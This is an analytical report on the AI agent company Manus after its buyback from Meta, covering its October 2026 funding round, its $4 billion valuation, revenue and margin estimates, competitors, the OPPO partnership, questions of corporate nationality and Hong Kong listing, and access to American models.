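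Butterfly Effect said on 8 October that it had "recently" completed the round, and it named the five investors. It did not say how much each paid, which group company issued the shares, or whether any of them received a board seat. In *谁在给Manus定价* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, Wang Zhiyuan complains that the announcement contains about one sentence of useful information and compares it to a delivery receipt.

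The company disclosed more about its hiring. On the same day, it advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing, to applicants in China and abroad, according to 张. Manus had about 100 employees when Meta bought it, and a person close to the company told 杨 that the team had changed little since. If so, filling the new jobs would enlarge the team by roughly a sixth.

*Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) describes the round as a return to the Chinese market. The Beijing jobs fit that description, but the company had no product on sale in China yet.

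### Why the new investors came in only after the buyback

Bloomberg Law reported that in May the founders hoped to pay Meta with money from new investors and possibly some of their own. Chinese regulators stopped an attempt of this kind, according to 金融界's *消息称Manus开启新一轮融资，估值有望翻倍至40亿美元* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. They insisted that the deal restore the situation before Meta's purchase, which ruled out new shareholders. The founders and earlier investors therefore bought the company first, and Boyu and IDG could invest only once Manus was independent again.

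虎嗅网 reports that the round took five weeks from first negotiations to completion, so talks would have begun around 1 September, when Manus formally resumed independent operations. The same article says the overall plan dates from July and included a study of a Hong Kong listing.

Bloomberg reported on 17 September that a $500 million round was close to completion, but its sources warned that the terms could still change. The new investors' identities were not yet public, and Manus, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund had not responded to requests for comment, according to 凤凰网's *消息称Manus即将完成5亿美元融资，估值40亿美元* (2026).

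### The five investors

**Boyu Capital** is a Chinese private equity firm. Private equity firms usually invest in larger and older companies than venture capital firms do. Manus was four years old, but few venture funds could comfortably lead a round this large.

**IDG Capital** is one of China's oldest venture capital firms and was an early investor in Tencent. The split of the lead investment between Boyu and IDG is not public.

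**Tencent** invests its own money, which comes mostly from games, advertising and payments. The buyback made it Manus's largest shareholder. The Financial Times reported in July that Tencent would hold a minority stake without control, and that Manus would keep operating independently out of Singapore. 凤凰网's *消息称腾讯洽谈欲成为Manus最大股东* (2026) summarises that report.

Tencent also has a business reason to own part of Manus. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts in May that agents were a breakthrough use of AI and that Tencent's platforms were well suited to hosting them. Tencent was testing an agent inside WeChat at the time of the July report, and Xiao Hong, Manus's chief executive, was among the first outsiders invited to try it. He knew WeChat well because his previous company made customer management software for it. The Star's *Tencent in talks to acquire large stake in Manus* (2026) describes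 Tencent as leading the buyback talks.

Besides Manus, Tencent has pursued an investment in DeepSeek, the Chinese model developer. The Information reported in April that Tencent and Alibaba were discussing an investment. By October, Tencent and the battery maker CATL were reportedly backing a round of about $12 billion, according to TechNode.

**HSG** has also invested in Moonshot, whose Kimi models compete with Manus for office work. HSG and Tencent put about $10 million into Butterfly Effect before the Benchmark round, and the figures in SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup behind Manus reportedly raises $75M in funding* (2025) imply that the company was then valued at about $100 million. The reported valuation in October was 40 times as high.

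**ZhenFund** normally invests much earlier than this. Early investors often join later rounds to keep their percentage stake from shrinking, and ZhenFund may have joined this one only for that reason. HSG and ZhenFund, like Boyu and IDG, raise their funds from outside investors.

### The $4 billion valuation

Like Bloomberg, 杨 attributes the $4 billion figure to people with knowledge of the round. He still calls it a "target" on the day the company announced the round was complete. 张 presents it as the price investors paid, but the only source she names for it is Bloomberg's earlier report.

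虎嗅网 is more sceptical and suggests that the number is simply double the $2 billion buyback price. That seems too dismissive, since Bloomberg and 杨 both cite people familiar with the round, though these may be the same people. The target was probably real, but it is not known whether the investors agreed to that price.

The reports also don't specify whether the $4 billion includes the new investment. The table shows the difference this makes for a round of exactly $500 million, assuming that Manus issued only new shares and that the number of shares did not otherwise change after the buyback.

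| | If $4 billion is post-money | If $4 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the investment | $3.5 billion | $4 billion |
| Value after the investment | $4 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Stake sold in the round | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| What a 15% shareholder would hold afterwards if it bought nothing | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Rise in the share price since the buyback | 75% | 100% |

The company raised more than $500 million, so the stake it sold should be slightly larger than the table shows. If it raised $550 million, for example, the stake would be 13.8% or 12.1%.

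According to 金融界, Bloomberg reported that the valuation would double to $4 billion once the round was complete. This wording fits a post-money figure slightly better, but news reports use such phrases loosely, and a Chinese summary of an English article is a poor basis for choosing between the two columns.

The last row of the table matters for the claim that Manus doubled in value. If the $4 billion valuation was post-money, investors who bought at $2 billion in August had a paper gain of 75% on those shares by October. They had doubled their money only if it was pre-money.

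The 75% gain in about two months is measured from an August price that was not an ordinary market price, since it roughly matched what Meta had paid in December. 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026) cites a Chinese business newspaper's view that the shares may have been fairly cheap, given how fast Manus had grown under Meta. Much of the increase in value may therefore have occurred before August, without any transaction to record it.

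The October valuation is somewhat more credible because the new lead investors, Boyu and IDG, had reason to bargain for a low price. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund already owned shares, so a high valuation benefited them on paper. If they had supplied all the money, the valuation would have been weaker evidence of what an outsider would pay.

The price is harder to interpret because the investors' other rights aren't public. Venture contracts in China often require a company, and sometimes its founders, to buy back an investor's shares if the company hasn't listed by a certain date. Suppose Boyu had a right to its money back plus 8% a year if Manus failed to list within five years. Its investment would then resemble a loan with a chance of a large profit, and Boyu could accept a higher valuation than an investor without that protection. No one has reported whether the Manus deal includes such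 a clause.

### Is the $500 million new working capital?

The money from the round probably went to Manus, although the company has not confirmed this. Investors in a round sometimes also buy existing shares, and the sellers of those shares keep the money. If Boyu and IDG had bought shares from the investors who paid Meta in August, the round would in effect have repaid those investors for part of the buyback.

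虎嗅网 rejects this possibility. Wang writes that he first assumed the money was for settling accounts with Meta, because the two deals came so close together, but concluded that they were separate. He says the $2 billion passed between the shareholders and Meta without adding to Manus's bank balance, while all of the October money went to the company rather than to existing shareholders. He doesn't cite a document or a named person for the claim about the October money.

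The other reports mostly support him. Caixin wrote in August that the earlier investors had already bought the company back, weeks before Bloomberg described the new round as unfinished. Shareholders were the buyers, so there is no obvious reason for Manus itself to owe Meta the price. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also invested in the October round, which would make little sense if its main purpose was to repay them.

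The round could still have included a smaller sale of existing shares alongside the new ones, but no outlet has reported that any of the October money went to the founders or another shareholder. Bloomberg reported that the founders were among the buyers, but how they financed their part is not public.

How Manus will spend the money is even less certain. 张 writes that it will help the company expand its general agents and return to the Chinese market. This is a reasonable inference from the recruitment in Beijing, but the company's announcement contained no spending plan.

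A stock market listing would probably settle several of these questions, because companies that list in Hong Kong must describe their earlier funding rounds in the prospectus, including the price investors paid and how the company used the money. 香港商報's *Manus母企蝴蝶效應完成新一輪逾5億美元上市前融資 博裕投資、IDG資本領投* (2026) calls the October deal "pre-IPO" financing, which usually means the last round before a company sells shares to the public. That label looks premature, because a source told Reuters, according to AsiaOne, that Manus would not begin the listing process in Hong Kong before 2027. The Financial Times also reported in July that the company might first have to restructure to satisfy Chinese regulators.

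### Why did the company name no American investor?

American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI are the best-supported explanation. An American investor in this round would have had more trouble than Benchmark did in 2025 arguing that Manus was not really a Chinese company, because the Chinese government had since successfully claimed authority over Manus and a Beijing company announced the round.

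American investors also had political reasons to stay away. Fortune reported that Senator John Cornyn and others had attacked Benchmark's investment. A firm that invested after the Chinese order could have expected harsher criticism. This is an inference from the reaction to Benchmark's investment, though, since no American firm has said publicly that it considered the October round and declined.

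The evidence that China kept Americans out is weaker. Regulators reportedly barred new investors from the buyback, but that rule would have applied to Chinese newcomers too. Benchmark was an earlier investor, so strictly restoring the previous ownership would have returned its shares, but Tencent took over that stake instead. The published reports don't establish whether Benchmark didn't want the stake or the authorities preferred a Chinese owner.

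Manus may also not have needed American money. It raised more than $500 million within about five weeks from five investors, three of whom already knew the company well.

The round could have included American money even though no American investors were named. Boyu, IDG, HSG and ZhenFund don't normally publish full lists of their own investors, so an American university or pension fund could own a small part of Manus through one of them. The company also didn't say its list of five investors was complete.

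### How large was the round?

张 calls the round the largest single one for a Chinese start-up built around agents. Bloomberg's sources expected the deal to make Manus the most valuable such start-up. Both comparisons exclude companies that develop their own language models, which raise far more.

| Company | Main product | Amount raised | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | General agents | More than $500 million | $4 billion |
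| Evoken (China) | Lovart, a design agent | Not reported | $3 billion |
| Nous Research | A consumer agent | $90 million | Not reported |
| Instinct | A personal agent | Not reported | $10 billion |
| DeepSeek (China) | Language models | About $12 billion, still in talks in October | Not reported |

The Evoken figure comes from 金融界 and refers to a round still in progress in September. Deutscher reports the Nous Research round, which was announced the day before Manus's. DeepSeek was seeking about 24 times as much as Manus raised. The gap is less surprising given that DeepSeek has to pay to train its own models and Manus doesn't.

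The strangest comparison is Instinct, which according to 虎嗅网 had 14 employees and no revenue, yet saw its valuation rise from $2.5 billion to $10 billion between two rounds a month apart. Wang takes this as a sign that investors have no consistent way of pricing agent companies. Manus has paying customers and a working product, so it looks cheap beside Instinct, but that is weak support for Manus's price if Instinct's valuation is mostly speculation.

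## Does the business support the reported $4 billion valuation?

The reported $4 billion valuation is 8 to 10 times Manus's revenue run rate in June 2026. That is a reasonable price if the company has kept most of that revenue, which had more than tripled in six months. But Meta owned Manus during those months and promoted it to advertisers. Manus has published no revenue figure since the split and has not disclosed its profit margin. Much larger companies also now offer similar agents.

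### Revenue from August 2025 to June 2026

Manus first disclosed its revenue on 20 August 2025, when Ji Yichao said at an event in Singapore that the run rate was $90 million, according to TechNode's *Manus AI reports 90 million annualized revenue* (2025). On 17 December, Manus announced annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million and a run rate of more than $125 million. The difference of about $25 million came from usage-based and other revenue. Manus is private and doesn't publish accounts that would confirm these figures.

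In June 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that Manus's run rate had reached $400 million to $500 million "as of recent weeks". Reuters could not verify this, and Manus did not immediately comment. Sacra estimates $450 million for the same month, the midpoint of that range, so its estimate may not be independent evidence.

Revenue grew between 3.2 and 4 times under Meta, measured from the December run rate to the June run rate. Several articles say it grew four- or fivefold because they compare the June run rate with the $100 million ARR from December, which is a different measure.

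The December figures fit what is known about Manus's customers. An October 2026 essay on 虎嗅网 cites a Chinese news report that Manus had 4.5 million registered users in December 2025, about 5% of whom paid. That would be 225,000 subscribers. An ARR of $100 million would then average about $37 a month per subscriber, close to the $39 price of one of Manus's main plans.

Manus's growth before the sale seems to have been uneven. The company said in December that it had been growing by more than 20% a month since it released Manus 1.5 on 16 October. If it meant its revenue run rate, that figure was at most about $87 million in mid-October, slightly below the August level. Sales therefore seem to have stalled for about two months, soon after OpenAI added an agent mode to ChatGPT, and picked up again with Manus 1.5.

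### What the run rate leaves out

If revenue grew steadily between the published figures, customers had paid Manus only about $50 million in total when it announced the $125 million run rate.

Manus has never published its cancellation rate. Suppose the June run rate was $450 million and Manus stopped winning new customers. If it lost 5% of its revenue each month, the run rate would fall to about $331 million after six months. At 20% a month, it would fall to about $118 million. Rapid sign-ups can hide a high cancellation rate for a while, so a loss of new customers from Meta could expose cancellations that the June figure didn't show.

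One-off purchases add to the uncertainty. Usage-based and other revenue made up about a fifth of the run rate in December. If the share was the same in June, $80 million to $100 million of the run rate depended on customers continuing to buy extra credits or other services outside their subscriptions.

Manus may also have lost customers because of the August data deletion, which closed some accounts for two days. Analyses published in October still use the June figures because nothing newer is available.

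### Why the multiple fell while the price doubled

Investors often compare companies by revenue multiple, which is a company's price divided by its annual revenue. The table uses $2 billion for Meta's purchase, although the reported price was "more than" $2 billion.

| Deal | Price | Revenue figure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's purchase, December 2025 | $2 billion | ARR of $100 million | 20 |
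| Meta's purchase, December 2025 | $2 billion | Run rate of $125 million | 16 |
| Buyback, August 2026 | $2 billion | June run rate of $400 million to $500 million | 4 to 5 |
| Funding round, October 2026 | $4 billion | June run rate of $400 million to $500 million | 8 to 10 |

The multiple fell because revenue grew faster than the price. The price doubled between December and October, while the revenue run rate had already more than tripled by June. 钛媒体's *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法* concludes that Manus was cheaper relative to revenue in October than when Meta bought it.

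Expected growth explains much of the difference. At 20% a month, a run rate of $125 million becomes about $373 million in six months. Meta therefore paid 16 times Manus's run rate at the time, but only about 5 times the run rate it could expect by the following summer if growth continued. For the October investors to pay the same multiple of expected revenue, Manus would have to reach a run rate of roughly $750 million within six months. Few people would count on that, because Manus had just lost its largest sales channel.

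Meta also bought control and could use the technology in its own advertising business. The October investors got minority stakes, so they had less reason to pay extra. If the $4 billion includes about $500 million of new cash, the investors valued the existing business at $3.5 billion, or 7 to 9 times the June run rate.

The lower multiple gives the investors some protection. Manus's run rate would have to fall by half, to between $200 million and $250 million, before the $4 billion valuation was as high a multiple of revenue as Meta paid. The run rate could fall that far if most of the growth came from Meta.

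### How much of the growth depended on Meta?

Meta began promoting Manus to advertisers within two months of buying it. On 21 February 2026, users noticed a Manus shortcut in the menu of Ads Manager, the tool businesses use to run campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, according to PPC Land's *Manus AI lands inside Meta Ads Manager changing how advertisers work* (2026). Social Media Today reported that some advertisers also saw a pop-up suggesting they try it. 钛媒体 puts the potential audience at more than 10 million advertisers and says Meta later extended the integration to WhatsApp Business and Instagram.

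A start-up would normally have to pay a lot to reach that many businesses. *大厂夹缝中的Manus* (霍如筠, 2026) quotes Guo Tao, an adviser to Wuhan's commerce bureau, who calls the growth "event-driven" and expects it to slow sharply if the revenue came mainly through Meta.

Manus's earlier growth gives some reason to doubt that Meta was responsible for most of the increase. The run rate rose by about 21% to 26% a month between December and June, only slightly faster than the 20% or more that Manus had reported before the sale. At 20% a month, it would still have reached about $373 million by June. But start-ups usually grow more slowly in percentage terms as they get bigger, and Manus had stalled only a few months earlier, so Meta's promotion may have kept the rate from falling.

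The number of customers needed also suggests that Ads Manager wasn't the only source of new subscribers. If subscriptions still made up four fifths of revenue and the average payment hadn't changed, a run rate of $450 million would require about 810,000 subscribers, or 585,000 more than in December. Nearly 6% of Meta's 10 million advertisers would have had to subscribe to account for that increase. That is a high share for a new tool in a menu, especially since The Keyword's *Manus AI testing shows mixed results in Meta Ads Manager* describes a gradual rollout. Larger plans for businesses would reduce the number needed, though, and Meta's name may have attracted customers who never opened Ads Manager.

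Manus may also have lost revenue from Meta itself in the split. Meta's employees used Manus for internal projects until June, but neither company has said whether Meta paid for this or whether any payments counted toward the run rate.

Manus kept some of what it had gained from Meta. Customers can still connect the agent to their Meta advertising accounts, and existing subscribers already know about Manus without Meta's promotion. The new customers who came through Meta are harder to replace, because Meta now has its own agent to promote in the same places. The first revenue figure for a full quarter after September would be much more informative than any of these estimates.

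### Credits, tokens and margins

Manus's subscriptions include credits, which its agent uses as it works. According to Sacra, the $39 plan came with 3,900 credits a month and the $199 plan with 19,900, or about one cent per credit. Asplund's *Manus at $90M/year* reports that a task took 200 to 900 credits in 2025, depending on complexity. At that price, a task cost customers roughly $2 to $9.

That money has to cover the language model's tokens, the virtual machine and any outside services the agent uses. Soon after the launch, Manus was paying Anthropic an average of $2 per task, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in Osawa's *Salesforce and Manus Show the High Cost of Agents*. At that cost, the cheapest tasks would have made no money even before Manus paid for the virtual machine. A 500-credit task would have brought in $5, leaving $3 after the payment to Anthropic.

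Manus pays for every call it makes to other companies' models, so its costs grow with each task. Sacra nonetheless describes its marginal costs as low, because each new user mainly generates more of these calls. Adding a customer costs a conventional software company very little, so its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) is typically 75% to 80%, according to 钛媒体.

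Free users make the problem worse. In 2025 they got 300 credits a day, according to Asplund. A free user who used the full allowance every day would consume about 9,000 credits a month, more than twice the number included in the $39 plan. Most probably used far less, but about 95% of registered users weren't paying.

Manus's margins appear to have been thin in 2025, judging by its own token count. The company said it had processed more than 147 trillion tokens by December. If all of them had been cached input, for which Anthropic charged $0.30 per million tokens on Claude Sonnet, they would have cost about $44 million, nearly all that customers had paid Manus by then. New input and the model's answers cost much more, so the total bill at Anthropic's list prices would probably have exceeded Manus's revenue.

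Manus almost certainly paid less than that for part of the work, because it also used cheaper models and may have had volume discounts. Its average cost must also have fallen well below the early $2. The company had started 80 million virtual machines by December, and at $2 each they would have cost $160 million, more than its estimated revenue and all its reported funding combined. (A single large task can start many machines, so the cost per task could have been higher than the cost per machine.)

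虎嗅网 points out that Manus has not disclosed its margin. 霍 gives a gross margin of about 50% but names no source. The figure may come from *Gross profit per token*, a comparison of AI companies by the investor Tunguz. It uses 50% for Manus and labels the figure an estimate based on what is typical for similar businesses.

Whether $4 billion is cheap depends heavily on Manus's gross margin. At a 50% margin, revenue of $450 million leaves $225 million in gross profit, and the valuation is about 18 times that. The multiple rises to about 36 at a 25% margin and falls to about 12 at the 75% margin of a conventional software company. Manus also has to pay for salaries, research and marketing out of gross profit, so it could still lose money overall at a 50% margin.

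Manus's costs may be falling. If the 32% saving it reports for its new harness applied to all its direct costs, a margin of 50% would rise to 66%. Manus Flex, which lets customers pay model providers directly, should also raise the margin because Manus no longer has to buy those tokens. But it would also lower revenue, because those payments would no longer go through Manus. A smaller run rate in 2027 could therefore reflect this change in billing as well as a loss of customers.

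### Competitors in late 2026

Meta's Muse is the most direct competitor. Meta launched it in early September 2026, and the app had more than 3.4 million downloads in under three weeks, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by 钛媒体. On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. That is more than twice the number of registered users Manus had worldwide in December 2025, but it doesn't measure how many people use Muse regularly or pay for it.

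Like Manus, Muse can plan a task, use a browser and keep working in the cloud after the user closes the app. It also works inside WhatsApp. On 29 September Meta announced connections to Shopify, QuickBooks, Stripe, Slack and other business services, so Muse now competes for the small businesses that Manus reached through Meta.

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases. It launched them in September for its more expensive plans and on 2 December opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Many people who might subscribe to Manus already pay for ChatGPT, so they can now get an agent at no extra charge.

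Free software also limits what Manus can charge. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, paying only for the model, though it takes more technical skill to set up than Manus does. According to 霍, open-source developers built an imitation called OpenManus within three hours of Manus becoming famous. 虎嗅网 says OpenManus could do most of what Manus's launch demonstration showed, but that its developers didn't keep up with Manus's improvements.

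In China, Manus would compete with companies that already supply the software people use at work. Tencent's WorkBuddy had more than 20 million visits in June 2026, 霍 reports. Alibaba and ByteDance have each combined several agents into one product and linked it to their office apps, DingTalk and Feishu. Tencent is also Manus's largest outside investor, so it could help Manus reach Chinese customers or keep them for WorkBuddy.

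Chinese consumers are also less willing to pay for software. 霍 cites a forecast from the research firm IDC that Chinese businesses will spend 44.9 billion yuan on agents in 2026, while the consumer market is worth only a few billion. Manus has sold mainly to individuals and small teams, so it may need a different product to earn much in China.

### Will model makers absorb the product?

According to 虎嗅网's essay, Manus is in a difficult position because model makers were going to build agents anyway. Model makers train their models to use tools and operate computers, and an agent is the obvious product to build from those skills. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in mid-May 2026, mainly because of Claude Code and similar tools.

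The essay compares this with Xiao Hong's earlier businesses, which built tools for WeChat. One formatted articles, a task far from WeChat's main business, and survived for years. In May 2020, Tencent blocked WeTool, another company's product for managing customers through personal WeChat accounts. Xiao had already launched a similar tool that used WeChat's official interface for businesses, so he gained many of WeTool's customers. He had predicted what Tencent would allow, but an agent company has no such safe option if model makers want the whole market.

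New products also give the company a shorter lead than they used to. Monica, the company's browser extension, had more than a year before Chinese model makers released similar ones. Manus launched in March 2025, and ChatGPT had an agent mode by the middle of the year. By then another company, Writer, had also scored about 61% on the hardest questions in the GAIA test, compared with 57.7% for Manus.

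Model makers also have a cost advantage. Anthropic can supply its own agent with Claude at cost, while Manus pays Anthropic's price and so helps fund a competitor. Sacra adds that the largest companies can sell agents cheaply to attract customers for their other services. Asplund worries that new technical standards make it easy for any agent to connect to outside tools, an ability that once helped set Manus apart.

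The first argument for an independent Manus is that it can use whichever model is best or cheapest for each step, while OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to use their own. This also helps in negotiations, because Manus can threaten to move work to another supplier. As 虎嗅网 notes, the advantage depends on the leading models being similar in quality. If one is far ahead, Manus must pay what its maker charges or do without it.

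Some businesses also prefer not to depend on a single large supplier. Microsoft made Manus a launch partner for Agent 365, its system for managing agents in companies, so Manus can sell to Microsoft's customers even though Microsoft has its own agents.

Independence could also help Manus get access to other companies' services. On 21 September Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its website, saying it was unauthorised. Meta's size didn't prevent this, and online shops may be more cautious about an agent from a company that competes with them for advertising. But Amazon could also block Manus as unauthorised, and a small company would have less to offer in return for permission.

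Manus is also trying to give customers reasons to stay that don't depend on the model. A Cue agent with its own email address and wallet builds up messages, payments and records that a customer would lose by switching. This works only if customers trust an agent with their money and correspondence, and Cue is too new to show whether they will.

Revenue so far partly supports the optimists. ChatGPT has had an agent mode since mid-2025, yet Manus's run rate rose from $90 million in August 2025 to at least $400 million in June 2026. Perplexity, which also sells access to several models, raised its annualised revenue from $305 million to $450 million in one month in early 2026, after it launched an agent and began charging by usage, according to 虎嗅网. Customers were evidently willing to pay for an agent from a company that wasn't a leading model maker, although neither Muse nor Dots existed then.

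### The OPPO partnership

On 13 October 2026, five days after the funding announcement, the Chinese phone maker OPPO said it would build Manus into its phones. Manus will work through a new Agent Mode in AI Mind Pilot, OPPO's assistant, starting with the Find X10 series. Gizchina's *OPPO and Manus Announced a New Ai Agent for The Find X10* (2026) dates the phones' global launch to 21 October.

The main benefit for users is that the agent can work with what is already on the phone. In an example from OPPO, reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *OPPO Partners with Manus to Bring Agentic AI Experiences to Smartphones* (2026), someone planning a trip asks for an itinerary. The assistant finds the flight tickets, hotel bookings and restaurant reservations in different apps, so the user doesn't have to collect and upload them, and combines them with information from the web.

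The OPPO partnership could replace some of the customers Manus once got through Meta, but Manus's position on the phone is weaker than the announcement suggests. According to DoNews' *OPPO成了 Manus第一个国内客户* (2026), Agent Mode also offers ChatGPT, and users can connect an existing subscription to either service. Users deal mainly with OPPO's assistant, so OPPO could add more agents or replace Manus with little change to the phone. ByteDance has a stronger position in its partnership with the phone maker Nubia, where the assistant is named after ByteDance's own product, Doubao.

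DoNews describes OPPO as Manus's first customer in China, but when the companies announced the partnership, they had not said which countries would get the feature, and they have not published the financial terms. OPPO will give users a free allowance. If Manus has to pay for the tasks it covers, a popular phone could raise Manus's token bill well before it brings in many subscribers.

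## Is Manus now a Chinese company, and what follows if it is?

News outlets disagree about Manus's nationality. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) places it in Singapore, while TechNode called it a "Chinese AI agent" when reporting the October funding round. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, asked in April whether Manus was Chinese, Singaporean or both. By October it had become more Chinese, because investors, most of them Chinese, had replaced Meta as its owners, and it was recruiting in Beijing and preparing a product for China. But its existing business and the servers that hold its users' data were still outside China.

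The answer affects how Manus can list its shares and whether it can keep buying some American models.

### What each marker shows

| Marker | Position in autumn 2026 | Points to |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Companies in Singapore and Beijing, and a Cayman Islands parent at least until 2025 | Unclear |
| Headquarters | Singapore, according to a July report of the investors' plans | Singapore |
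| Ownership | The founders and mostly Chinese investors | China |
| Founders | Built the business in China | China |
| Staff | Core team moved to Singapore in 2025, new jobs in Beijing | Both |
| Data storage | United States and Singapore | Outside China |
| Market | Sales abroad, with a Chinese version in preparation | Outside China for now |

Registration is the hardest to determine. *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), by the international law firm Withers, says that Meta bought Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company. A year earlier, Semafor's source had said the parent was in the Cayman Islands. Both can be right if the Cayman company owned the Singapore one. The structure since the buyback is not public, and eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* says the company gave few details about its future ownership.

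The Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., was part of the business before the headquarters moved to Singapore. Manus' *Platform Service Terms* (2025), dated a week before the March 2025 launch, already identified it as the owner of the product's intellectual property. Withers thinks the restructuring later that year "very likely" transferred intellectual property to Singapore, but under these terms the Singapore company already claimed at least some of it. The terms are weak evidence of ownership because they don't show who employed the engineers or how the Singapore company acquired their work. China also seems to have looked beyond such paperwork in its review.

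Ownership has changed most since December 2025, when Meta promised that no Chinese stake would remain. Caixin Global (2026) describes Tencent as the largest shareholder, while The Star reported in July that Tencent was negotiating to become the largest *external* shareholder, which would allow the founders to own more. No one has published the percentages, which matter for Manus's access to American models.

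凤凰网's *一天收到上千份简历，融资5亿美元，Manus北京大举人招人* (2026) lists Beijing openings in product development, research, operations and growth, a wider range than a local sales team would need. Manus marked one opening as especially sought after, for an engineer to work on the agent's harness. The harness is the core of Manus's product, so filling that job would bring some of the company's most important work back to Beijing. Xiao Hong, the chief executive, said more than a thousand résumés arrived within a day of a hiring notice in late September.

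The strongest evidence that Manus is not a Chinese company is its data storage, but this shows only where the company keeps user data. Manus said in August that it keeps this data in the United States and Singapore. Manus's *Data retention policy*, in the app directory of the workplace chat service Slack, says that all data is stored on Amazon's cloud in the eastern United States. The two statements may differ because the Slack entry covers only part of the service.

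Neither statement establishes who can read the data, since an engineer in Beijing could in principle open a file on a server in Virginia. The Slack entry says that employees should have only the access they need for their work, but doesn't restrict which country they work from. The 2025 service terms also let Manus's "affiliates" use customers' data to run the service, and a sister company in Beijing could be an affiliate.

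### Did the Beijing company survive?

Morgan Lewis wrote in May that the original Chinese company had been dissolved before Meta's purchase. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, the company that announced the funding round, still exists. 凤凰网 found it in October in Qichacha, a commercial database of Chinese company records. The entry gives an address in Beijing's Haidian district and names Xiao as legal representative, the person who can act for a company under Chinese law.

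Morgan Lewis may have meant Beijing Red Butterfly Technology, which launched Manus, according to partners at the Beijing law firm JT&N. Or Morgan Lewis may have treated the closure of most of the Chinese business as the end of the company.

The Beijing company may not own the other Manus companies, although Chinese business media often call it Manus's "parent". According to JT&N's partners, the founders and investors held it through companies in the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong in early 2025. That structure would make it a subsidiary. The Beijing company may have announced the round simply because the post was on WeChat and addressed a Chinese audience.

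### The plan for a joint venture in China

The Beijing company, or a new one alongside it, could still become the parent. In June, Reuters relayed a report that Manus was considering restructuring as a joint venture incorporated in China, which would be a Chinese company with both Chinese and foreign shareholders. The foreign shareholder could be, for example, one of the investors' dollar funds or the existing Cayman company.

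A customer in Berlin could still have a contract with the Singapore company, and her files could stay in Virginia, but the Singapore company would belong to a Chinese one. If another American buyer then wanted Manus, it would have to buy either a Chinese company or a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Chinese officials would have a much simpler claim to authority over either deal than they had over Meta's purchase.

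Manus has not announced that it carried out the plan. In October, AsiaOne described the plan as a possibility reported in June, and 凤凰网 wrote on the day of the funding announcement that Manus was reportedly still exploring a restructuring to prepare for a Hong Kong listing. Manus had probably not carried out the plan by then, although a private company could do so without telling the public.

### Two ways to list in Hong Kong

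A source told Reuters that Manus would not start the listing process before 2027. The company has to decide before then which part of the group would sell shares.

In a *red chip* listing, an offshore company, often in the Cayman Islands, sells the shares and owns the business in mainland China through subsidiaries. Foreign venture funds have long liked this arrangement, partly because they can sell their shares fairly easily after the listing. (The term originally referred to offshore companies under Chinese state control, but lawyers now use it for private ones too.) In an *H-share* listing, a company incorporated in mainland China sells its own shares in Hong Kong. Chinese company law governs it, and it owns any foreign businesses as subsidiaries.

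Both routes remain legal. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which must clear Chinese companies' overseas listings, kept red chips available when it introduced its current filing system in 2023. Withers describes them as a "policy-disfavoured exception" in practice. In March 2026 the CSRC confirmed that it had asked some companies to dismantle their offshore structures before proceeding with their listings, citing unclear ownership and regulatory risk.

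The approval figures support this. Only one red chip company reportedly got clearance for a Hong Kong listing in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 in a comparable period of 2025. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, though it covers only one quarter and the commission still says it decides case by case.

Manus's sale shows why regulators might prefer H-shares. Whoever buys an offshore parent company also gets its Chinese business, whereas the controlling shares of an H-share company are in a Chinese company.

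Manus could try to qualify as an exception. Withers expects less resistance to red chips that have genuine offshore operations, foreign ownership or long-standing investment arrangements. Manus has customers abroad and a real office in Singapore, but its best-known foreign owners, Benchmark and Meta, have gone, and regulators scrutinize recently built structures more closely. China has also just refused to accept that the company's move to Singapore exempts it from a security review. An H-share listing therefore looks more likely, and a joint venture incorporated in China would be a natural step toward one.

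The conversion would have to start with a Chinese company acquiring the Singapore business, probably from the Cayman parent. The investors would exchange their Cayman shares for shares in the Chinese company, which would then have to become a joint-stock company, the form that can sell shares to the public. Each exchange can create a tax bill, and funds that invested dollars may need approvals to hold the new shares. Withers reports that investment contracts began to provide for both kinds of listing in 2025, so the October investors may have agreed on the choice in advance.

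### Can Manus still buy American models?

On 5 September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models that Manus was using, tightened its rules on Chinese customers. It already refused to serve users in China, but said that some groups were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that the new rule applies to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in regions Anthropic doesn't serve. The rule also covers their foreign operations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

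Whether Manus is above that line depends on figures that are not public and on how Anthropic counts. The stakes in the table are invented for illustration.

| Shareholder | Invented stake |
|---|---|
| Founders and employees | 42% |
| Tencent | 25% |
| HSG and ZhenFund | 23% |
| Boyu and IDG | 10% |

If all five investment firms count as Chinese, they own 58% and the rule applies. But venture funds invest other people's money. If half of the money behind HSG's and ZhenFund's stake came from American institutions, and Anthropic left that half out, the total would fall to 46.5% and the rule would not apply. The reported wording refers to ownership by companies, so the founders' shares may not count. If Anthropic counted Chinese individuals as well, the rule would probably apply under any realistic split.

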